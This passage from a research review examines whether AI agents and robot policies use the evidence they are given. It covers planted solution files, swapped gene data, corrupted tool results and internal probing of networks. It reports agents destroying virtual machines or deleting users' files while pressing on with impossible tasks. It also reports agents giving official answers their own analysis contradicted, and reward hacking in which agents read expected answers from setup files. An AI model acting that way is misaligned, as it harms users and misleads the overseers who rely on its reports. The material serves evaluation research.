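|---|---|---|---|---|---|
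| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 78.6% | 49.9% | 44.5%, 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench | 98.2% | 17.4% | 53.4% | 5.9% | 45.9%, 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.3% | 40.5%, 43.1% |

A file name is weaker evidence of a solution than the solution itself, since solution.sh could be an empty template. But a more explicit name made little difference. In one SWE-Bench set-up, gpt-oss-120b used a file called SOLUTION.sh in 8.4% of runs and one called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0%. The AppWorld documentation stated clearly what the command did, and agents used that command least of all.

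The agents could use the solutions. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to look for the file and run it, the model did so in 95.0% of Terminal-Bench runs and solved 81.7% of the tasks. Both models in the table are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

### Tools, reasoning effort, prompts and training

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often with more reasoning, in 11% of runs at low effort, 28% at medium and 37% at high. On AppWorld, it almost never used the solution at any effort level.

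Changing the prompt had a smaller effect. On Terminal-Bench, the rate rose from 23.1% with a basic prompt to 29.3% with an instruction to explore, and to 37.1% with an added instruction to investigate every file the agent discovered. The Terminal-Bench figures in the table come from this last prompt. So in more than half the runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the file, it disregarded an explicit instruction as well as the solution.

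Giving agents a file-editing tool as well as the command line made them use the solution less often in all four combinations of model and scaffold. For gpt-oss-120b, their rate of use fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one scaffold and from 16.0% to 8.4% in the other. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor start editing before exploring their environment.

The paper also concludes that the settings that make agents most curious give the best results on the ordinary benchmarks. This is true of the prompts but not of the editor, which raised gpt-oss-120b's success on ordinary SWE-Bench from 5.8% to 50.8% in one scaffold but made the model less likely to use a planted solution.

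Narrow training had mixed effects on how often agents used a planted solution. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy solved more tasks at the first attempt (44.2% versus 34.5%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% versus 6.3%). Given ten attempts at each task, the broadly trained copy used the solution at least once on 41.5% of tasks, and the narrowly trained copy did so on 26.9%. On SWE-Bench, however, a copy trained on similar repair tasks used the solution more often than the broadly trained one (21.5% versus 14.8%).

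### Did the agents think it was cheating?

An agent might leave a labelled solution unopened because opening it looks like cheating, and some researchers would call it cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid the answers to text-based games in a simulated file system and counted any reading of them as reward hacking, which means succeeding in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Twelve models read the answers in 12.7% of trials on average, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 11%. In a related experiment, five models cheated less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and even less when it forbade hacking. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) likewise includes an audit prompt that instructs a judge to fail agents that open or copy from the solution folder.

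Engländer and colleagues tested a related explanation, that agents suspected a trap. They used a language model to review the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each discovery the agent did not act on. It identified no cases where an agent suspected a trap, and the agent said it preferred its own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. In over 96% of cases on SWE-Bench, the agents never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned it in 50.0% of cases and mentioned it without planning to look at it in another 44.6%.

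The judge had no category for agents that declined to use a file because they thought it would be cheating. It could have classified these cases as preference for the agent's own approach, or as mention without action if the agent gave no reason. Concern about cheating could therefore explain up to half of gpt-oss-120b's cases on Terminal-Bench. It is a less likely explanation on SWE-Bench, unless training had taught the agents to avoid such files without comment.

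The 95.0% rate under a direct order does not settle whether agents otherwise held back because they thought using the solution was not allowed, since the order also gave them permission. The instruction to investigate every file gave permission too, without singling out the solution, and it raised the rate by only eight points. Agents also do not always avoid answers they are not supposed to use. In an audit of 500 successful runs, *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 24 cases of reward hacking, including eight in which the agent read the expected answer from the task's setup files.

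A better test would state that agents may use anything they find, or plant evidence that nobody could consider off limits.

### Editing the data behind a scientific question

When a user supplies data and asks for an analysis, an agent has no reason to think that opening the file is cheating. Zhang and Li applied their null, withdrawal and swap edits to BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions based on published single-cell studies. Of its 193 questions, 22 could be answered by calculating one statistic from the supplied data. They dropped four of these because the data did not support the official answer, leaving 18.

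They chose the statistic for each question in advance and recalculated it on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also passed all the files, including the originals, through the same program, because during development one agent had detected a swap from an old file name left in a header.

One question is which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. For each gene, the statistic is its average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. PECAM1, the official answer, has the highest value, so the data support it. The withdrawal deletes PECAM1 from the file. The swap exchanges the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so the data then support PAX7.

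Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) credits a correct answer only if the agent also responds to both changes:

EGA = Pr[*a*(*E*) = *c*, and (*a*(*E*ᵂ) ≠ *a*(*E*) or the agent flags *E*ᵂ), and *a*(*E*ˢ) = *c*′].

Here *a* is the agent's answer, *E* the original data, *E*ᵂ the data after withdrawal and *E*ˢ the data after the swap. The official answer is *c*, and *c*′ is the answer the swapped data support. To flag the data is to state that they do not support an answer. The agents ran this question 16 times:

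| Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | Values swapped | Counts towards EGA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a flag | PAX7 | Yes |
| 2 (GPT-5.6-Terra) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, no flag | PAX7 | No |
| 11 (all other runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, no flag | PECAM1 | No |

Ordinary accuracy on this question is 100% (16 out of 16), while EGA is 19% (3 out of 16). The two GPT-5.6-Terra runs probably reached PECAM1 after its deletion by ruling out the other genes, since those are well-known markers of other cells.

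### Correct answers that did not follow the data

Over all 18 questions, the three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% with only the question and some background, and their average EGA was 41%.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed swapped data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
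| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

As with vision models that can answer without the image, the 83% does not show that the models relied on memory when they had the data. EGA tests this more directly by changing the data. After a withdrawal, the Claude models reported in only 35% of runs that the data did not determine the answer, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the official answer. After a swap, they followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the official answer in 30%.

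Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA, partly because it often changed its answer after a withdrawal without flagging that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required an explicit flag, every agent's EGA fell to between 17% and 28%.

EGA can also penalise good judgement. If a file contradicts well-established biology, an error in the file may be more likely than a discovery. In one run, Sonnet found that a gene for rod cells in the eye was most active in cone cells, concluded that its column "looks mis-annotated", and kept the textbook answer. EGA counts that as a failure, although many scientists would do the same.

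This objection does not apply to all the failures. Most runs that kept the official answer mentioned no conflict, and agents followed swaps that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, in only 67% of runs. However, when agents kept the official answer after a swap, they claimed that the data fully supported it in only 13% of runs, so they did not usually present it as a finding.

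### Hiding the names of the genes

To test whether prior knowledge was competing with the data, Zhang and Li replaced gene names with arbitrary codes in ten questions and their data files. The evidence stayed the same, but the models could no longer use what they remembered about each gene. The Claude models' results changed as follows:

| Measure | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
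| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed swapped data | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

The models could therefore analyse the data well enough to follow a swap, but often failed to do so because the names were familiar. With codes, the agents also had no reason to suspect a labelling error, so the experiment does not show whether they had weighed and rejected the data under the familiar names or had hardly considered them.

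With real names, agents followed the swap in 62% of runs where they had answered correctly without data and in 57% of the others. This fits the explanation less well, because if prior knowledge always competed with the data, the first figure should have been lower than the second.

### Why the scores and the judges missed it

BAISBench compares each answer with a fixed key. The Claude models still earned 77% of the available credit after the evidence was removed. When the evidence was swapped, BAISBench gave full marks for ignoring the new data and none for following it, as would any scorer that only checks answers against the original key.

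A language-model judge had a better chance, because it also read a condensed record of the analysis. Zhang and Li compared pairs of runs on swapped data in which one followed the new evidence and the other did not. The judge gave the better score to the run that followed the evidence only 12% of the time, with ties counted as half. It had received the official answer and did not know the data had been swapped, so it tended to treat agreement with that answer as a sign of good work. In one case, it gave 6 out of 10 to a run in which Sonnet reported that the relevant gene was absent and called its answer "a low-confidence extrapolation".

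Zhang and Li then told the judge to give low scores to answers that the agent's own analysis didn't support, even if they matched the key. The 12% rose to 83%, and the score for Sonnet's answer fell to 2 out of 10. They also added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". Agents never chose it with intact data but chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs, which cut the credit for the official answer from 77% to 31%. The option helped little with swaps, where the data do support an answer.

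Scorers can make the opposite mistake when a problem is too hard for the agent, and miss that it used the evidence. In a synthetic genetics problem, Opus estimated the difference between two groups as 1.87, then as −1.87 after the researchers swapped the groups. The sign changed correctly, but the true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so Opus scored zero both times, the same as an agent that had ignored the swap.

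### Evidence ignored during an investigation

Researchers can also check whether an agent neglected evidence by examining the record of its work, without altering the evidence it receives. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), covers more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown chemicals. The researchers had a language model label each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of belief in a sample of the records, and mark the connections between them. On 25 records that human experts also labelled, the model agreed with them 95.7% of the time.

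The agent gathered a result and went on without using it in 68% of the records. It revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%. A long investigation counts toward the 68% even if the agent left just one result unused. Unused evidence was most common, at 82%, in routine workflows, where agents performed best. Some of those results were probably redundant, and an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The labels also depend on what the agents wrote down, and the three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, are no longer current.

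In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) could check more precisely where agents lost evidence. Their agents answered 158 questions by running PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator that always gives the same output for the same input. The researchers re-ran all 11,007 of the agents' simulations to check whether each agent had calculated the correct value, seen it, and answered with it.

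In one question, GPT-5.1 had to choose between acidities of 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. The simulator's report gave the correct value, 2.751. The agent had also asked for a file of its own, which gave the value as 2.75065. It read only that file, cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

This happened much more often when the agent had to open the report than when the scaffold placed the report directly in the conversation. Given a table of contents and the option to read sections, GPT-5.2 left the report unopened in 60% of runs:

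| Stage (GPT-5.2) | Report in the conversation | Report in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated the correct value | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| Saw it, if calculated | 96.6% | 90.7% |
| Answered with it, if seen | 95.3% | 82.4% |

The researchers continued the same saved runs with each form of delivery to rule out differences in the simulations. GPT-5.2 was 71.2% accurate when the report was in the conversation and 61.8% accurate when it was in a file. Telling the agent to round correctly did not help. When told that the report was authoritative, the agent opened it every time and answered correctly in 98.8% of cases where it saw the right value.

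The agent's own file came from the same simulation run, so the agent had not ignored the simulation. The substitution mattered because the answer options differed only in the last digit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also read its own files often, but it made the truncation error in only 1 of the 35 cases where it was possible, compared with 26 of 35 for GPT-5.2.

### Pressing on with an impossible task

Evidence can also show that an agent should stop. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 desktop tasks in which the sensible response was to question the request or look more closely. In one, the user wanted to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. In another, the user asked for a 20,000-gigabyte partition, which was more than the disk could hold. Some agents kept trying after the first failure and damaged the virtual machine so badly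 that it would not start.

On the 30 contradictory or impossible tasks, the models showed an intention to press on in 87.4% of cases and carried it out in 28.9%. The second figure is lower partly because nearly half of these tasks could not be completed. Across all 90 tasks, the intention rate was 80.8%.

The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the rates do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The agents also did not always have to find the evidence. The request itself contained the contradiction about the confidential files, and some agents justified what they did by saying the user had asked for it. These agents deferred too much to one input. But agents failed to look at readily available evidence when they chose between two scripts by name, without reading either, and deleted all the user's files.

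### Accepting corrupted tool results

Agents can also rely on evidence too much. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results that 14 models received from three tools. They rewrote web search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. They also inserted false claims into summaries written by a second language model and changed the numbers returned by a program that ran calculations.

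| Tool | Gave the corrupted answer | Did so on questions it could answer without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Much of the 68.0% may be reasonable. People use web search because a model's memory goes out of date, and the agents had no uncorrupted results to compare with the corrupted ones. The models also accepted false answers more often for facts that change quickly. The last column is stronger evidence of over-reliance, though even when a model recalls a fact correctly, it can be reasonable for it to conclude that the fact has changed. When the false value was unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the models still accepted it in 12.6% of cases, which is harder to excuse.

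Some models noticed an error and repeated it anyway. When two Qwen models gave a corrupted calculation as their answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and included the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a corrupted search result or calculation included a warning to the user. In the withdrawal tests, too, agents often noticed that a gene was missing but still gave the official answer.

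### How agents can trust evidence too little and too much

Part of the apparent contradiction comes from scoring. A data file with swapped genes and a search result naming the wrong chancellor both contain false information that looks genuine. Zhang and Li test whether the answer depends on the supplied data, so they count following the false information as success, whereas Yang and colleagues test whether the answer is true and count it as failure. An agent that always trusted the evidence would score well on the swapped genes and badly on the corrupted search results, and an agent that always trusted its memory would do the reverse.

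Agents sometimes ignore information they are given and sometimes follow it too far, and they can make both errors on the same kind of question. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, told models to assume something that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as that heavy rain makes deserts expand, then asked a yes-or-no question about the consequences. The models made both errors, and their accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

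Which error an agent makes seems to depend on how the evidence arrives and how much the agent already knows. A search result answers a question the agent has just asked, while a planted solution appears unrequested in a list of files, and the agent has to analyse gene data to get an answer. Presentation can matter a great deal. In a comparison of six models, Yang and colleagues found that agents accepted corrupted calculations 40.2% of the time when a tool returned them, but 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. The agents' access to tools also differed between these conditions, so presentation may not explain the whole gap.

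An agent should weigh its own confidence against the reliability of the source. Suppose it is 90% sure the answer is A, and a source gives B, the only alternative. If the source is right 99% of the time, the odds in favour of B are (0.1 × 0.99) to (0.9 × 0.01), or 11 to 1, and the agent should change its answer. If the source is right 80% of the time, the odds in favour of B are (0.1 × 0.8) to (0.9 × 0.2), or 4 to 9, and the agent should keep A.

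Yang and colleagues labelled corrupted search results as high or low in reliability and told six models to take the labels into account. The models made little use of the labels, accepting 74.9% of the results marked high and 70.3% of those marked low. Prompting them to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced their acceptance of corrupted calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%, but reduced their acceptance of corrupted search results only from 75.4% to 70.0%.

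## Looking inside the network for unused information

If someone asks a robot for the milk and it fetches the ketchup, its behaviour shows that the request had too little effect, but not why. The network may have lost the word "milk", or kept it without passing it to the part that produces movements. The word may also have reached that part but had less influence than the familiar scene. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which of these happened.

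Researchers have three main tools for looking inside a network. A saliency map shows which parts of an image the output is sensitive to. A probe shows what information can be read from the network's internal activity. Activation patching copies activity from one run into another to see whether the behaviour changes. Patching gives the strongest evidence because it tests how the activity affects behaviour, but its results can also mislead.

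### Saliency maps suggest where to look

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. They compared the network's scores for the possible moves before and after each blur:

*S* = ½ Σ (score before − score after)².

If blurring the ball lowers one move's score from 2 to 1 and leaves the others alone, the ball's saliency is 0.5.

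One of their agents beat the computer opponent at Pong over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted very little besides the agent's own paddle, and it didn't highlight the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game was fully predictable. But they blurred only the current frame, and this agent had a memory of earlier frames. It could still have worked out the ball's position from those frames, so the map doesn't show that the agent ignored the ball.

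The maps did better in a test where the researchers knew the answer. They added a few pixels to the screen that revealed an expert's preferred move, then trained agents to imitate the expert. They trained other agents the same way, but with random pixels. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hint. A tester who already suspected the hint could have checked by making it show the wrong move, so the maps are useful for finding what to suspect.

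Researchers have often treated such suspicions as findings. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with further experiments. Atrey and colleagues then tested three saliency-based explanations by altering the games.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through it. The map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers shifted the bricks, the highlighting grew weaker on one side of the screen and stronger on the other, so it seemed to depend on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

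In the maze game Amidar, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, or replaced it at intervals with zero or a random number. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, but the score's saliency followed nearly the same pattern in every case. The map correctly indicated that the score mattered, though it couldn't show which changes to the score would do the most harm. The third explanation was that enemies became more salient as they approached the player, but the measurements showed almost no relationship between distance and saliency.

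Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to explore hypotheses, not to explain behaviour. The Pong experiments with a hidden opponent support this advice, since heat maps had not indicated the results in advance.

### Robots that encode a new request but keep to the old one

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues combined swap tests with several methods for looking inside robot policies. They tested two VLA policies and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. In each scene from LIBERO's Object suite, they named a different object that was visible and within reach. They also ran the test in six scenes with real robots.

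| Policy | Went for requested object | Completed request | Went for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
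| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The robots usually completed the original task, so clumsiness can't explain these failures. FastWAM and LingBot-VA learned to predict future images, but did no better than the VLA policies.

The researchers then used probes, which are simple classifiers, to check whether π0.5 and GR00T had encoded the new request. In each of ten simulated scenes, they gave each policy six instructions, one for each object, and averaged the network's activity over the words of the instruction. From these averages, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in held-out cases. The same was true in the real scenes.

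This rules out the explanation that the network loses the request altogether. But the probe used the activity at the positions of the instruction's own words, so it could have succeeded just by detecting the word "milk", even if the network had neither located the milk nor passed the request to the part that produces movements. The probe was also about as accurate before the policies had learned these tasks as afterwards, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how the policies behave.

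A related measure, how much variation a reconstruction of the network's activity captures, can mislead in the same way. Grant and colleagues replaced part of π0.5's internal activity with a simplified reconstruction. A version based on an average over the 50 movements the policy was planning captured over 95% of the variation in what it was meant to reproduce. But the policy's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, apparently because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from grasping it.

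### Reading the planned movement layer by layer

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the instruction affected the movements the network was computing. Policies such as π0.5 start with random numbers and refine them into a series of movements, which takes π0.5 ten steps. Each step passes through many layers, and normally only the last layer's output goes to the final stage, which converts it into movements. The researchers applied that final stage after every layer to estimate what movement the network would have produced if it had stopped there.

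They did this with the original instruction and with altered ones, while keeping the images, the arm's position and the starting random numbers the same. They then calculated the average squared difference between the two predictions:

*D* = (1/*d*) Σ (*â*_new − *â*_original)²,

where *â* is a predicted movement and *d* is the number of values compared. In all four policies, naming an object that wasn't in the scene generally made the smallest difference, naming another visible object made a larger one, and a random sentence made the largest.

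The instruction therefore did affect the part that produces movements. But *D* ignores the direction of the change, so it measures sensitivity to the instruction rather than adherence to it. Random sentences changed the movements most, although most of them gave the robot nothing it could do. The measurements also come from a single successful run for each policy. Checking whether the predicted movement shifted towards the newly named object would have been more informative.

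To estimate how much each input contributed, the researchers multiplied the attention weights by the information passed along and added up the results separately for words, images and the robot's own state. The instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% for π0.5 on LIBERO and 18.5% to 23.4% for GR00T. On real robots, it was 9.7% and 13.5%.

Jiang and colleagues describe these contributions as weak, but nobody knows how large the instruction's share should be for a policy that follows instructions properly. Their results suggest that the share is a poor guide to behaviour. For π0.5, it barely varied across LIBERO, yet when given a random sentence instead of the instruction, the policy succeeded in 78.6% of Long episodes and only 11.7% of Goal episodes. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the share was only about 1.7%, but a random sentence still cut π0.5's success from 72.8%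 to 48.9%.

They also give an example of attention going to the wrong object. When the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the words naming the target still attended mainly to the part of the image showing the tomato sauce, and the arm picked up the tomato sauce. In the study that moved a wine bottle, however, π0.5's attention followed the named object to its new place. Attention may follow a moved object more readily than it switches to a different one, but one example is not enough to establish this.

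Fine-tuning may have contributed to the problem. Before fine-tuning, the activity produced by different instructions grouped mainly by the requested object, but afterwards the activity in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. One would expect this change if training had mostly paired each scene with one task. But the researchers didn't alter the grouping to see whether the robot's choices changed, and they don't claim that it causes the failures.

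### Editing where a network places the cheese

To find out whether internal activity affects behavior, researchers have to change it. Suppose a robot runs once with the instruction "cup" and once with "bowl". If researchers copy one layer's activity from the "bowl" run into the "cup" run and the arm reaches for the bowl, that layer carries information that can determine the choice. If nothing changes, the layer may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may have compensated for the edit.

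In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the top right corner. During training, this agent's cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five area in that corner. In 5,239 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It did so more often when the cheese was nearby, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner.

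The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers whose positions correspond roughly to places in the maze. The researchers found eleven channels that became active where the cheese was. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the point where the two routes separated. The move changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

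The comparison works like a null edit and a swap inside the network. The 11% shows how much the agent reacted to other differences between the mazes, and the rest of the 40% suggests that the channels affect its choices mainly through the cheese's location.

The researchers could redirect the agent by changing one number out of 32,768. When they raised the value at one place in a channel, the agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability (a geometric mean) that the agent would take each step on the direct route to a chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that they didn't find.

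In one example, the researchers copied in activity from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner. The agent ignored that location, just as it often ignored distant cheese. At least in such cases, the network seems to register the cheese's location but give it too little weight, so better vision wouldn't solve the problem.

Each edit worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference in the network's activity with and without the cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to seek the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. Finding activity that affects a choice therefore doesn't mean that editing it can both strengthen and weaken the behaviour.

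### What empty instructions and copied activity show in robots

Grant and colleagues tested five VLA policies in over 420,000 episodes, along with a policy that receives no language. They began with a behavioural test, running the policies with an empty instruction. The table gives success with the correct instruction, then with none:

| Policy | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
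| π0.5 | 91.0%, 31.6% | 91.0%, 55.0% | 92.6%, 5.8% | 86.4%, 56.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0%, 96.0% | 92.0%, 58.0% | 98.0%, 12.0% | not given |
| X-VLA | 100.0%, 60.0% | 98.0%, 48.0% | 94.0%, 10.0% | 87.6%, 28.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0%, 70.0% | not given | 97.0%, 0.0% | 83.0%, 67.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2%, 0.0% | not given | not given | not given |

Without an instruction, the policies did worst in the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. Results in the Object suite vary much more than that would explain. SmolVLA failed all 500 episodes with an empty instruction, possibly because the empty instruction disrupted it, as a black image can, rather than because it depends heavily on language. In swap tests by Zhang and colleagues, a SmolVLA policy asked for a different object usually still went for the one normally requested in that scene.

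They then tried to restore π0.5's lost performance. With the instruction still empty, they copied in activity recorded from the vision-language part of the network during a run with the correct instruction. Success rose from 6% to 80% in the Goal suite and from 22% to 70% in the Object suite. They present this as evidence that vision dominates, but that part of the network also processes words, so the copied activity could have restored the missing instruction.

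Their main experiment, which they call cross-task injection, had four steps:

1. They recorded the network's activity while the policy successfully did task A.
2. They put the policy in the scene for task B and gave it the instruction for B.
3. At every moment, they overwrote some of its activity with the activity from the same moment of task A.
4. They checked whether each movement was more like the policy's movements in task A or in task B.

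The comparison excludes movements that were about equally similar to both tasks. Of the rest, 99.6% were more like task A for π0.5 (over 1,968 episodes), 99.8% for X-VLA, 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, 57.0% for GR00T and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

A movement unrelated to either task will resemble task A's about half the time, so a rate of about half doesn't mean that task A controlled half the movements. When the researchers gave π0.5 random activity of the same strength, 45.5% of its movements were more like task A's than the other task's. The copied activity may therefore have disrupted GR00T and SmolVLA more than it redirected them. The averages also combine very different results, such as SmolVLA's rates of 78.6% when the researchers overwrote the part that produces movements and 25.6% when they overwrote the vision-language part. Because of how SmolVLA's software runs its layers, they also replaced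 less of its activity, so its rate isn't directly comparable with π0.5's.

The 99.6% is less surprising than it seems, because Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in the part of π0.5 that produces movements. Little besides the final conversion into movements came after those layers, so the network had almost no chance to adjust to the new scene. Even a policy that used its camera perfectly would probably have repeated the old movements. Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 replays movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. Their experiment shows that the last layers specify such movements, but not that the policy normally selects them without using the camera.

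### The same test on a real arm

They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm, using two of its tasks: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they asked the arm to move the toy but copied in activity from the stacking task, it stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. In the reverse case, it moved the toy in 18 of 26. It did the wrong task in 0 of 49 trials with no copied activity and in 1 of 48 with random activity.

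Next, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. With copied activity, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, even if that meant grasping at nothing. Without it, the arm went to the object's new position. The normal policy was therefore using its camera to find the object, at least over that distance, and the copied activity had overridden that information.

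Another of their experiments gives better evidence about language because it left most of the network free to respond to the scene. They replaced each instruction with filler words of the same length, in scenes where several tasks were possible. Then, at one early layer of π0.5's vision-language part, they added the average difference in activity between the real instruction and the filler. The robot completed the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 of 150 when they added a random change of the same size. Similar edits worked in four of the five policies. They failed in OpenVLA-OFT, which follows instructions well in the Goal suite, so a failed edit doesn't show that a policy can't use language.

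### When a cheaper version of patching fails

Activation patching needs a separate run for every layer and position that researchers want to test. Attribution patching saves time by estimating all the effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of slopes:

effect ≈ (*a*_clean − *a*_altered) × slope.

Here *a* is the activity at one place in the network, measured in one run with the correct instruction and in another with an altered instruction. The slope is how fast the output changes when *a* changes slightly in the altered run.

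The estimate is good only if the slope stays about the same between the two values. Suppose part of the network contributes *a* − 1 to the output when its activity *a* exceeds 1, and nothing otherwise. If the activity is 0 in the altered run and 3 in the clean run, copying the clean value into the altered run changes the output by 2. But the slope at 0 is 0, so attribution patching predicts no effect.

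In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the shortcut with real patching on 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's Long tasks. They altered the instructions in several ways, such as using synonyms, reversing directions, or naming objects that were not there. The shortcut's estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the actual effects for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 for π0.5. The worst errors for π0.5 came from reversing directions such as "left" and "right". In several layers, the shortcut predicted almost no effect where real patching showed a large one. A tester who used only the shortcut could have concluded that π0.5 hardly used direction words in those layers.

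For GR00T, where the shortcut worked, reversing directions barely changed the overall pattern of activity but had some of the largest effects on the predicted movements. The size of an internal change is therefore no better a guide to its importance than the share of attention. Naming an absent object had little effect in either policy, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' layer-by-layer predictions.

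Only some instructions contain a direction to reverse, so the large effects may partly reflect those particular tasks rather than the type of change. Wulff and Cangelosi also measured every predicted movement against the original demonstration. A large effect therefore means that the prediction moved closer to that demonstration or further from it, but not that the policy followed the altered instruction. To test that, they suggest letting the policy act, or comparing its predictions with a new correct answer, as a swap test does.

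### How a language model settles conflicting instructions

Similar questions arise when a language model follows the user's message instead of the system message. *How Language Models Choose Sides* found that Llama 8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. Just before the model began its answer, a probe predicted with 97% accuracy which message it would follow, compared with 50% for guessing.

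Much of that accuracy was possible without looking inside the model. A classifier given only which requirements were in conflict, how each message was worded, and which message contained which requirement was right 80% of the time, so the internal activity added 17 percentage points. That activity indicated only which message the model would follow, not whether the model represented the system message as having priority.

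The researchers then tried to change the outcome on four kinds of conflict by adding a direction to the model's activity, meaning a fixed pattern of small increases and decreases. They took their directions from probes, so each one pointed towards activity that usually came before the model followed the system message. The results were very different:

| Direction added | Followed the system message |
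|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| The one that best separated the two outcomes | 15.6% |
| The average of four directions, one for each kind of conflict | 53.0% |

The direction that best predicted the model's choice was almost useless for changing it. A probe can pick up something that accompanies a choice without causing it. The researchers tested each conflict both ways round, and even with the best edit, the model still almost never followed the system message in two of the eight combinations.

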